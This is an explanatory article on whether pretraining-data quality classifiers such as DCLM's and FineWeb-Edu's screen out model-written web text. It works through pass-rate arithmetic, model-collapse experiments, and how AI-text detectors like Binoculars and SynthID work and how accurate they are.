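# Can pretraining quality filters keep out model-generated text?

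## What a quality classifier measures, and why it was expected to catch machine text

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. In openly published corpora, that text comes mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in regular snapshots called crawls. The April 2024 crawl alone contains 2.7 billion pages, according to *FineWeb*, an online report by the company Hugging Face on how it turned 96 crawls into training data. Much of what a crawler fetches is of little use, such as menus, adverts, strings of keywords and duplicated pages. Developers discard most of it, and often remove the largest share with a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document's quality to determine whether it enters the corpus.

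*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Some of this text is erroneous or repetitive enough to harm a model trained on it. People often assume that quality filters will remove the harmful text, because the filters are meant to remove bad pages regardless of who or what wrote them. How far this is true depends on what the filters' classifiers compute.

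### From crawl to corpus

The first step is text extraction, in which a program separates the article from the rest of the raw HTML that a crawler stores. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but they keep most of the clutter. In one example, a 1990 newspaper list of flea markets comes with dozens of menu entries, from "Obituaries" to "Gift Subscriptions". Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, found that these files are at least twice as long as the text that better extractors produce, and that switching to a better extractor raised the resulting models' average benchmark score by at least 2.5 points.

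The next filters are rules, simple tests that need no trained quality model. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) blocked known adult sites, kept only pages that a language identifier scored as English with at least 0.65 confidence, and dropped pages with too much repetition. They later added rules against placeholder text such as "lorem ipsum", and three rules of their own. These three remove a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. All of these rules test form, so a fluent article in tidy paragraphs passes them whether a person or a model wrote it.

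To remove copies, the FineWeb deduplication method breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints in any group agree. If s is the similarity of their five-word runs, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, or 56% at a similarity of 0.7 and 98.8% at 0.85. The method therefore catches near-copies, but it does little to remove a thousand versions of the same article that a language model has written in different words.

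After extraction and the first rules, Penedo and colleagues had about 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Deduplication within each crawl reduced these to 20 trillion, and the remaining rules reduced them to 15 trillion. The classifier then kept 1.3 trillion, which make up FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of the dataset.

### How the DCLM classifier scores a page

DataComp-LM (DCLM) is a testbed for comparing ways of selecting pretraining data. Its standard dataset relies on a classifier built with fastText, a text classification library. Li and colleagues trained the classifier on 200,000 positive examples, drawn from synthetic instructions and popular answers on a Reddit forum, and 200,000 ordinary web pages as negatives.

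The model holds a vector, a list of numbers, for every word and every pair of adjacent words. To score a page it averages the vectors of everything on the page, v₁ to vₙ, and applies a linear classifier with weights w:

z = w · (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The score is the predicted probability that the page belongs with the positive examples. Rearranging the first line shows that z is also the average of the separate products w · v₁, w · v₂ and so on. After training, each word and word pair therefore has one fixed number, its product with w, and a page's score depends only on the average of those numbers. A page that averages 0.4 scores 0.60, and one that averages −2 scores 0.12.

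This means the classifier takes very little compute to run, but its score can't reflect word order beyond adjacent pairs. Swapping "Paris" and "Madrid" throughout a geography lesson would fill it with errors but leave nearly the same words and most of the same pairs, so the score would hardly change. The classifier can detect errors only if they come with telltale vocabulary.

Li and colleagues ranked the documents by classifier score and kept the top tenth. Models trained on the top 15% and 20% did worse, scoring 39.8 and 38.7 points on their main average, against 41.0 for the top tenth. They also chose the classifier by comparing the scores of trained models. Among small models, those trained on data filtered with fastText scored 30.2 points, against 29.0 for a filter that kept text a language model could easily predict, 28.6 for one that used a language model to judge whether each page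 was useful, and 27.5 with no such filter. Human opinion of the pages played little part in these choices, and Li and colleagues found that human quality judgments are of only limited value for picking good training data.

### How FineWeb-Edu scores a page

Penedo and colleagues measured a narrower property, educational value. They had the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 by adding up points. A page earns one point for containing some basic information on an educational topic, and another for addressing elements pertinent to education, even in a disorganised way. The third point requires coherent text that introduces ideas from school curricula. The fourth goes to something like a textbook chapter, and the fifth to a page that is outstanding for teaching at primary or grade-school level. They did not instruct the model to judge who wrote the page or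 to check whether its statements are true.

Running so large a model over 15 trillion tokens would cost far too much, so they trained a small one to imitate its grades. An existing embedding model converts each page into a vector that represents its content and style, and a linear regression turns that vector into a number:

predicted grade = w · (embedding of the page) + b

They kept the embedding model fixed and fitted only the regression on 410,000 of the graded pages. The output is rounded to a whole number, so 2.6 counts as 3.

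The filter keeps pages that score 3 or higher. Hugging Face reports that this cut-off removed 92% of the dataset and that the scoring run took 6,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. A stricter cut-off improved the trained models on tests of knowledge and reasoning but clearly hurt them on two tests of everyday common sense, so Hugging Face chose 3 as a compromise. On pages held back for checking, the small model's agreement with Llama reached an F1 score of 82%, a measure that combines the share of its accepted pages that Llama also accepted with the share of Llama's accepted pages that it found.

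An embedding can capture more than an average over words and word pairs, so the FineWeb-Edu classifier is less crude than DCLM's, but it still responds to presentation. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted documents in Wikipedia's style and found that the classifier would reverse its decision for about 7% of them, letting in text it would otherwise have excluded.

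### A score is not a verdict on authorship

Both classifiers measure something narrower than the word "quality" suggests. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, uses the word for predicted usefulness in pretraining, and adds that this is itself only a proxy for benchmark results. The scores can mislead. When Ostendorff applied DCLM's classifier, which was trained on English text, to a mixed sample of the web, non-English sites got a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005, which is not a plausible measure of their relative quality. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, say curation pipelines rely on a strong assumption, that surface quality reflects content. The pipelines they tested removed deliberately faulty generated text because of its format, never because of its errors.

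A detector is a model or statistical test built to distinguish human writing from a language model's. Its sensitivity is the share of model-written texts it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts it flags, and its specificity is one minus that rate.

The share of a detector's flags that are wrong depends on its sensitivity, its false-positive rate, and the proportion of pages that a model wrote. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and 240 pages in a sample of 1,000 are model-written. It would flag 216 of those and 38 of the 760 human pages, so about 15% of its flags would be wrong. In an older sample of the same size with only 20 model-written pages, the same detector would flag 18 of them and 49 human pages, so most of its flags would be wrong.

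A quality filter sorts pages by quality rather than by whether a person or a model wrote them. It should give a high score to a chatbot's clear chemistry lesson and a low score to a person's rambling forum post about a broken boiler. One can still evaluate the filter as a detector by counting every rejected page as flagged. If FineWeb-Edu's cut-off removes 92% of model-written pages, its sensitivity is 92%. But if it also removes 92% of human-written pages, its false-positive rate is 92% too, and it doesn't separate the two groups.

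### Where the expectation came from

There was once good evidence that machine-generated text tended to be badly written. In *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality*, Bahri, Metzler and colleagues at Google (2020) ran detectors built to recognise the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 500 million English pages from Common Crawl. They wanted to know whether a high "machine-written" probability would indicate poor writing, more than whether a machine had written the page.

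Both detectors' scores correlated with human ratings of language quality. For each detector, the researchers drew 35 long pages from the bottom half-percent of its scores, 35 from the middle and 35 from the top. Two people rated the language of every page as incomprehensible, poorly written or reasonably good. For the OpenAI detector, the correlation between the human ratings and the ratings implied by its score was 0.74, compared with 0.45 for a spam classifier on the same pages. For the other detector, which is based on how predictable each word is, the correlation was 0.71.

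Those numbers deserve some caution. The sample was only 105 pages, and drawing them from the two extremes and the exact middle makes the correlation look stronger than it would across ordinary pages. The spam classifier was a weak baseline because it had been trained on emails. Bahri and colleagues also considered only language quality, so a fluent page full of false statements would have received the top score.

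In 2020, text that looked machine-written was mostly barely readable. Bahri and colleagues read the pages that the detectors scored highest and found text that seemed to have been translated from English into another language and back, sites selling essays to students, pages that strung keywords together to attract search engines, and pornographic sites with hidden paragraphs of nonsense. Most of this could have been produced without a neural language model, and people may have written some of it.

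Even then, Bahri and colleagues showed only that pages that looked machine-written tended to be bad. Someone relying on a quality filter needs a different result, that pages a model did write get low scores. Both results hold only as long as most machine text is junk.

The more general hope that selection will protect future models is a response to fears of model collapse, the loss of accuracy and variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. An early version appears in *Model Collapse Won’t Happen*, a 2022 essay mostly about image generators. It argues that recognising a good sample is easier than making one, so people who pick and share the best outputs will improve the data for later models. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that standard practices in model development and dataset curation can avoid the most widely discussed forms of collapse,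 though they take the threat to rare kinds of text seriously. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) notes that practitioners often filter out low-quality synthetic samples before retraining. This is easier than filtering web data, because developers who generate data on purpose know which samples are synthetic and can choose a suitable check, while crawled text has no such labels.

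Since 2020, language models have become able to write fluent, well-organised prose, often in the explanatory register that a classifier for educational value rewards. The classifiers have changed too. DCLM's, as *Gaperon* (2025) also points out, was trained partly on synthetic instructions as examples of good text. Hugging Face counted phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", in each crawl and found a steep rise after early 2023. Small models trained on those recent crawls nevertheless did well. Hugging Face concluded only that synthetic text did not seem to do drastic harm, and said that larger training runs might turn out differently.

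DCLM left every crawl from 2023 onwards out of its pool of raw text, partly to keep out large amounts of model-written text. It did not rely on its own classifier for this. A cut-off date needs no detector or quality score, but it also excludes everything people have written since.

### Three claims and one formula

"Quality filters will screen out poor machine text" bundles together several claims that need different evidence:

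- Bad model-written text gets low scores. To test this, take text known to make models worse and run the classifier on it.
- Whatever model-written text passes the filter is harmless. Scores cannot settle this one; somebody has to train models on the text that passes and measure them.
- The filtered corpus stays mostly human. This is a matter of counting, before and after the filter.

Any of these claims can hold while another fails. Suppose half of all model-written pages are junk and the filter rejects every one of them, so the claim about bad text is true. If the filter keeps 20% of the other half, which is fluent, it keeps 10% of model-written pages overall. If it keeps 8% of human-written pages, the model-written share of the corpus goes up.

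The calculation needs only two quantities. The prevalence, p, is the share of pages that contain model-written text before filtering. The pass-rate ratio, r, is the share of model-written pages the filter keeps, divided by the share of human-written pages it keeps. In the example just given, r is 10% divided by 8%, or 1.25.

To derive the share after filtering, write m for the fraction of model-written pages that the filter keeps and h for the fraction of human-written pages. Out of every N pages, pN are model-written, and pmN of those survive. Of the (1 − p)N human-written pages, (1 − p)hN survive. The model-written share of what remains is therefore

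pm / (pm + (1 − p)h)

and dividing top and bottom by h, with r = m/h, gives

share after filtering = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

If r = 1, the denominator is p + 1 − p = 1, so the share stays at p. A filter that passes both kinds of page at the same rate leaves the mix unchanged, whether it discards 92% of the pages or 99.9%, because the share after filtering depends only on the ratio of the two pass rates.

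For each of three values of p, the table gives the model-written share after filtering. The middle value is roughly the August 2026 estimate, which includes AI-edited pages.

| Pass-rate ratio r | p = 5% | p = 24% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 3.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 13.6% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 5% | 24% | 50% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 17.4% | 55.8% | 80% |

Human pages remain the majority as long as r is below (1 − p)/p. At a prevalence of 24% that limit is about 3.2, so a filter could keep machine pages at three times the rate of human pages and the corpus would still be mostly human. At 50% the limit is 1, so machine pages become the majority if the filter keeps them at any higher rate than human pages.

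In the formula, p should describe the pages that reach the classifier, because the rules and deduplication may already have changed the mix. Each step has its own pass-rate ratio, and multiplying these ratios gives the ratio for the whole pipeline. The formula also counts pages rather than tokens. If model-written pages are longer or shorter than human ones, their share of the tokens will differ from their share of the pages.

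Detector errors also affect r, because a detector has to label pages as model-written or human before their pass rates can be compared. The imaginary detector above has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. If 24% of pages are model-written, and a filter keeps 16% of those and 8% of human pages, the true r is 2. The measured r is about 1.8, because the detector flags some human pages and misses some model-written ones. Errors like these, if unrelated to the quality score, pull r towards 1 and make a filter look more neutral than it is.

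The type of cut-off also affects whether machine text displaces other pages. FineWeb-Edu keeps every page that scores at least 3, so chatbot articles that pass enlarge the corpus without pushing out human-written pages. DCLM keeps the top-scoring tenth of the pool. If that rule is applied afresh to a newer crawl, each machine page that reaches the top tenth takes another page's place.

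## Decide which model-written text is worth removing

The model-written text worth removing is degraded synthetic text, meaning text that makes a model trained on it worse. Authorship by a model is not a defect in itself, since developers now deliberately have language models rewrite web pages or write textbooks, and then train new models on the output. A filter that removed every model-written page would remove this kind of text too. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) systematically studies the prompts, generator models and source pages used to produce it. Much of the research on how degraded synthetic text harms models began with model collapse.

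### How repeated fitting loses variety

Model collapse occurs even when the model is just a normal distribution, the bell curve, which has only a mean and a variance. In each round, we draw n numbers from the current distribution, discard any earlier numbers, and fit a new normal distribution to the new ones. Each round represents a generation of models trained only on the previous generation's output.

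The standard fit takes the average of the n numbers as the new mean, and their average squared distance from that average as the new variance. This comes out slightly too small, because numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. If the current variance is σ², the shortfall is σ²/n on average:

expected new variance = σ² − σ²/n = σ² × (n − 1)/n

With n = 100, the variance shrinks by 1% a round on average, so about 37% of it is left after 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The loss is greatest in the tails. A value at least three original standard deviations from the mean turns up about once in 370 draws from the original distribution, but about once in 1.4 million draws from a fit with the same mean and 37% of the variance. In practice the mean also moves by a small random step each round, and nothing pulls it back to its original position.

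Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the shortfall, so the expected variance stays constant, but the collapse still happens. Each round now multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves only 99%. A few rare runs grow large and hold up the average. The typical run with n = 100 still ends up with about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that the variance goes to zero with probability 1, and that the chance of the standard deviation still exceeding ε after k rounds is at most

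(σ₀ / ε) × e^(−k / (4n − 1))

where σ₀ is the standard deviation at the start. For n = 100, this guarantees with 95% confidence that the standard deviation has fallen below a tenth of its starting value after about 2,100 rounds. For n = 1,000,000 the same guarantee takes about 21 million rounds.

Suresh and colleagues also studied a case closer to language, a model that only counts words and then generates a new corpus by sampling words at those frequencies. Once a word is missing from one generation, it can never return. A word that occurs λ times in the original corpus has a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k) of surviving k rounds. If it occurs 10 times, it has at least a 63% chance of surviving 10 rounds, but only a 10% to 26% chance of surviving 100. A word that occurs 1,000 times is almost certain to survive 100 rounds.

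Large corpora therefore collapse very slowly as a whole, but they can lose their rarest contents early. Schaeffer and colleagues applied a similar counting model to the roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text and concluded that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. They still expect some rare material to disappear, but say it is unclear how much or how quickly.

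### The experiments behind the dispute

Real language models also make errors that the bell curve leaves out, because they can't represent every distribution and training doesn't find the best possible fit. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when these errors accumulate. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For every block of 64 tokens in the training set, the model then wrote the next 64, producing a dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next generation on that dataset, continued to a ninth generation, and ran the whole experiment five times.

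They measured perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that a model's prediction leaves open at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. Training on generated text, with no original text kept, raised it by 20 to 28 points. When they mixed a random 10% of the original data into every generation and trained for ten passes instead of five, perplexity rose only slightly.

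The outputs got visibly worse. Given a passage about the builders of English church towers, the first model continued with a muddled paragraph on revival architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that repetition might be causing the collapse, so they penalised it during generation. Perplexity then doubled compared with the original experiment, so repetition was not the whole problem.

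This setup is harsher than web pretraining. It discards all or most of the human text after each round and skips the filtering a developer would do between generations. It also uses beam search, which favours highly probable continuations and so narrows the text from the start. Because the experiment fine-tunes a small model, it shows that collapse can happen but not how fast it would happen on the web.

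Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, challenged the assumption that new data replace old data. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, and had each model generate a new dataset of the same size. In one arm the new stories replaced the old ones, and in the other they were added to all the earlier ones. The table shows the loss on held-out stories (the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is again better).

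| Model | First model | Fourth model, data replaced | Fourth model, data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| GPT-2, 9M, low temperature | 1.82 | 5.82 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126M | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

The second row uses a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often. This text did far more damage when it replaced the original stories, but almost none when it was added to them.

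The accumulating models had more text to learn from, which might explain their advantage. To check, Gerstgrasser and colleagues also grew the replaced dataset to the same size, using only fresh output from the latest model. The fourth 9M model then reached 2.18, better than 2.39 but still clearly worse than where it started, so keeping the original stories did help.

They also proved a version of the result for linear regression. If each round adds T examples with d input variables and noise variance σ², the error after k rounds is

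data replaced: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × k

data accumulated: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the original under replacement, but only slightly over 1.6 times the original under accumulation. Accumulation adds less error because the newest batch makes up only 1/k of the dataset, so its noise contribution to the squared error is divided by k².

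A bound on the average error does not rule out harm. In a parallel experiment on pictures of faces, models trained on accumulated data kept the main kinds of variation, but the faces they generated no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. Accumulation also requires a larger training run every round. If developers instead train on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, the loss appears to level off, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, but no one had proved that it must. In the TinyStories experiment, an undegraded reference dataset protected the models even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written it.

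Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion about mixtures. In their simplest case, a linear regression with many more examples than input variables, the error on real data is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

n is now the total number of training examples, p is the share of them that is synthetic, and c² measures how far the relationship in the synthetic examples departs from the real one. More data shrinks the first term, but the second is a floor that remains however large the dataset grows. This floor is what they meant by collapse when they wrote that as little as 1% of synthetic data can cause it. The survey *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the figure as 0.1%. The floor exists for any synthetic share above zero, so neither number is a threshold.

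At p = 1%, the floor is only 0.0001c². If the noise and the mismatch are equal in size (σ² = c²), the floor exceeds the first term once there are more than 10,000 examples per input variable. At p = 24%, this happens at about 17 examples per input variable. "Collapse" here means that adding data stops helping, which can happen while the model is still very accurate.

This formula doesn't depend on who wrote the text. Dohmatob and colleagues count as synthetic any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, so human-written text that differs in the same way would do the same damage, and model-written text with c² close to zero would do almost none. They also trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on mixtures of original and regenerated children's stories. Even moderate amounts of good regenerated text slowed the improvement from additional data. They expected the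 improvement to level off eventually, but did not observe this in that experiment.

Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. Schaeffer, who is also an author of the accumulation paper, and colleagues reviewed 28 publications and found eight definitions. Under one, any increase in error is collapse, while another requires the error to grow without limit. In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called that collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

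### What larger training runs found

The growth of model-written text on the web provides a rough test at a more realistic scale. Hugging Face trained 192 models of 1.8 billion parameters, two for each of the 96 crawls behind FineWeb. Each model got its own random sample of 27 billion tokens. The samples were taken after the basic rules and deduplication but before any classifier for educational value, so no such classifier can have protected the models from model-written text. Each crawl's score was the average over the last three saved versions of both models.

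A count of seven expressions typical of ChatGPT, including "delve" and "certainly!", rose steeply after early 2023. Benchmark scores did not fall as the count rose, and the last few crawls had some of the stronger scores.

This comparison can't show that model-written text was harmless, let alone that it helped. Crawls differ in much more than their share of model-written text, and some performed far worse than others. Hugging Face checked whether changes in the most common web addresses or leaked benchmark questions could explain the differences, but found no conclusive explanation. An unrelated improvement could therefore have hidden real harm. The seven expressions are also a loose proxy, because people write "delve" too and plenty of ChatGPT's output contains none of them. We can't tell from a steep rise in these expressions what share of the pages a model wrote. If that share was still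 small, even quite bad text would have barely changed the average.

Isolating the effect requires varying the synthetic share while keeping everything else the same. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, did this with more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary Common Crawl text with three kinds of text from Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open language model. For two of them, the model rewrote existing pages, either in clear, Wikipedia-like prose or as questions and answers. For the third, it wrote new textbook chapters from keywords or outlines taken from the crawl.

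For each kind of synthetic text, they trained models on crawl text alone, on synthetic text alone, and on mixtures with one third or two thirds synthetic text. They then measured the loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 other collections of English text.

Rephrased pages alone were no better than the crawl. But at larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds crawl text reached the same loss as the crawl alone five to ten times faster. In a finer search over ten proportions, the best share of rephrased text was around 30%.

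Textbooks were riskier than rephrased pages. Training on textbooks alone, or on a mixture that was two thirds textbooks, gave clearly worse results than training on the crawl. With one third textbooks, the model overtook the crawl-only model after about 20 billion tokens. In the finer search, the best share of textbooks for smaller models and budgets was often below 5%. Kang and colleagues concluded that the textbook results follow the pattern that theories of collapse predict, while the rephrased results do not. This may be because rephrasing keeps most of the content of an existing page, whereas a textbook written from a few keywords contains only what the generator can supply.

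A more capable generator did not always produce better training text. Text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model worked better than text from a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion model gave no further gain, and its Wikipedia-style rewrites were consistently worse than the 8-billion model's. Model-written web text may therefore not become harmless just because the models writing it improve.

These experiments are much better evidence on cause than the comparison of crawls, but their synthetic text is unlike most of what a crawler finds. Kang and colleagues generated it for training, using prompts that asked for clarity and accuracy, and lightly filtered it. Their comparison text was unfiltered crawl, so part of the benefit of rephrasing may come from tidying messy pages. They judged the models mainly by loss. They also tested only one round of training on synthetic text, so the results provide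 little evidence about damage that builds up over generations.

*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) tested several generations of models on a small scale, using 192 chains of GPT-2 models trained on Wikipedia text or Shakespeare. The damage grew with the share of synthetic text. Drawing the synthetic text from several models instead of one helped modestly when all the training text was synthetic, but made no difference when half of it was.

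### A working list of harmful kinds

Based on these results and the junk found in crawls, a filter should catch five kinds of text. They differ in how much of the problem is visible on a single page, which matters because a quality classifier scores one page at a time.

| Kind | Visible within one document | Visible only across a corpus |
|---|---|---|
| False | Contradictions; factual errors, if one checks them against other sources | The same error on many pages |
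| Repetitive | Repeated lines, phrases and lists | Mirrors, templates, and one article in many wordings |
| Narrow | Very little | Missing topics, styles and rare words |
| Spam | Adverts, keyword strings and nonsense | Fluent filler published in bulk |
| Poor machine translation | Broken grammar and odd word choices | Many translations of the same source |

The sample outputs from Shumailov and colleagues include both sorts of falsehood. The first model's output mentioned an 18th-century church "which dates from the late 19th century", a contradiction that a careful reader can catch without looking anything up. The next model's output placed a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and nothing else in the sentence reveals the error. Catching errors like that requires checking facts or sources, which Zhang and colleagues also recommend.

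Even plain nonsense can get past the earlier filters. Zhang and colleagues searched FineWeb for the output of Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages, and found one such page. Its text came from a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word based on the few words before it. One sentence goes from the Red Sox playing the Dutch to the population of Las Vegas. The language filter checks only what language a page is in, and it correctly scored this one as English with a confidence of 0.985. FineWeb's pipeline kept only 3.0% of the archived maze pages.

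FineWeb has a rule for repetition within a page, which is easy to find, but repetition across pages is the larger problem. Hugging Face attributes most of the benefit of deduplication to removing huge clusters of near-identical documents that appear in every crawl, some with hundreds of thousands of copies. Any one document in a cluster might look acceptable by itself.

The reasons for including poor machine translation on the list are weaker than those for the other items. In 2020, Bahri and colleagues found text that had apparently been translated out of English and back, and it was plainly bad to read. But Kang and colleagues did not include translations among their synthetic types, and the collapse experiments did not isolate the effect of translations either. A fluent mistranslation is also harder to catch than a clumsy one, because you can only detect it by comparing it with the original.

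Narrowness is the hardest problem to spot by reading individual pages. A children's story about a girl who shares her toys is a good document, but ten million variations on it would make a poor corpus. Wang measured narrowness with Distinct-2, the number of different adjacent word pairs divided by the total number of pairs. It fell from 0.68 to 0.38 in the GPT-2 experiments. But a smaller vocabulary is not always harmful. Kang and colleagues found that synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of words than the crawl, yet models trained on mixtures containing it were often better.

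Myakala (2026), in *SynthSentry*, proposed screening a whole corpus for signs of synthetic text instead of judging each document. The screening has to allow for naturally repetitive human writing, such as legal documents, clinical notes and source code, and Myakala measured false alarms on all three. In a small fine-tuning test, the contaminated data did not reduce accuracy, so screening had no lost accuracy to recover. The test did show a risk in removing more text than was contaminated.

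## Choose a detector and find out its error rates on web pages

To calculate a filter's pass-rate ratio, an auditor needs to know which crawled pages are model-generated, and has to rely on a detector to identify them. Developers usually test detectors on clean, prepared texts, and error rates can be much higher on crawled pages.

### How the main kinds of detector work

The simplest detectors flag text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts well. They can miss model-generated text when its subject is odd. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a GPT-4 passage about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely occur together, so the passage has a higher perplexity than the average human text, and a perplexity test would class it as human.

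Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by comparing the text's perplexity with the perplexity that a model's own choices would have in the same places. It uses two closely related models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct. For a text of L tokens, x₁ to x_L, it computes

log PPL = −(1/L) × Σᵢ log P(xᵢ)

log X-PPL = −(1/L) × Σᵢ Σᵥ Q(v) × log P(v)

score = log PPL / log X-PPL

P is the probability that Falcon-7B-Instruct gives a token at position i, based on the text before it, and Q is the same probability from Falcon-7B. The first line uses only the tokens that appear in the text. The second averages over every token v that could have appeared, weighted by Q. Text that scores below 0.901 counts as machine-written.

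Suppose that at every position both models assign a 70% probability to the most likely word and 10% to each of three others. The second line is then 0.94. A text that uses the most likely word 85% of the time has a log perplexity of 0.65 and a score of 0.69, so Binoculars flags it. A text that uses it half the time has a log perplexity of 1.33 and a score of 1.41, so it passes as human. An odd subject raises both the top and the bottom of the fraction, and the capybara passage scored 0.73. In tests by Hans and colleagues on several kinds of document, Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts with a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

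To build a supervised classifier, a developer instead trains a neural network to separate labelled examples of human and model-written text. Pangram, a commercial detector from Pangram Labs, works this way. The company says it pushes false positives towards zero by hard-negative mining, in which it finds human texts that the classifier mislabels as model-written and trains it further on them. The company has also released an open model, built on Llama-3.2-3B, that sorts English text into human, AI-edited and AI-generated.

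A classifier can learn any difference between the human and machine text in its training data, including accidental ones. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, trained classifiers on Kazakh texts in which the machine passages were somewhat shorter than the human ones. At its default threshold, one classifier flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages as machine-written, but 24.4% when the passages were cut to their first 50 words, partly because it had learned to associate short passages with machine text. Xu and colleagues found in May 2026 that detectors also respond partly to traces of instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

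Watermarks require the generator's developer to plant a signal in the text as the model writes it. In Google's SynthID, the model draws several candidate words at each step according to its usual probabilities. A secret key, combined with the preceding words, gives each candidate a value of 0 or 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. SynthID then compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher value. With a single pair, the chosen word has the value 1 three times out of four, because it has 0 only when both candidates do. In a text of 200 words, about 150 would then have the value 1, compared with about 100, give or take 7, in a text without the watermark. The real signal is weaker, because the two candidates are often the same word when one word is much more probable than the others.

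Anyone with the key can look for this excess, but only in text from a generator that adds the watermark. Hans and colleagues point out that watermarking requires full control over the generative model. A crawl contains the output of many generators, and an auditor is unlikely to hold all the keys. Finding a watermark can confirm that a particular model wrote a page, but a page without one may still be model-generated.

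Finally, an auditor can ask a frontier model whether a text came from AI. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave each model a single document and a fixed prompt, with no examples, web access or other tools. The model had to judge who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. It had to list its observations with quotations, weigh them, and then estimate the share of the ideas and the share of the prose that came from AI, each from 0 to 1. A share of at least 0.5 counted as AI.

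This method worked badly with older models. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) judged the prose correctly 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 (late 2025) 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) 94%.

### Results on prepared test sets

Desai and colleagues ran their largest comparison on 36,427 documents from 24 public benchmarks, including news, essays, fiction, peer reviews and web text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97.3% of the fully AI-written texts, and Pangram 4.1 detected 96.7%. Among 9,687 English texts written by people, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

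Texts with human ideas and AI prose were harder, and Carbon recognised 81.3% of them. This group includes any human text that a model had rewritten or polished, however slightly. In the lightest version from one benchmark, the model had changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI only above a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues did not score it on this group. Whether a lightly corrected page counts as model-written is partly a matter of definition, so the count will vary between detectors that define it differently.

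Their human texts were also cleaner than a crawl. They left 2,002 human documents out of the false-positive test, including everything not in English, because they suspected machine translation. The excluded documents also included old web snippets with AI-written summaries attached and machine-translated spam. These exclusions make sense for testing detectors on texts of known authorship, but an auditor can't remove such pages from a crawl before running the detector. One of the researchers also works at Pangram Labs.

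Cheaper models made more mistakes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, wrongly flagged 2.15% of the human texts. When the researchers raised its threshold to bring that rate down to 1%, it detected only 62% of the texts containing AI prose, compared with 94.6% for Carbon.

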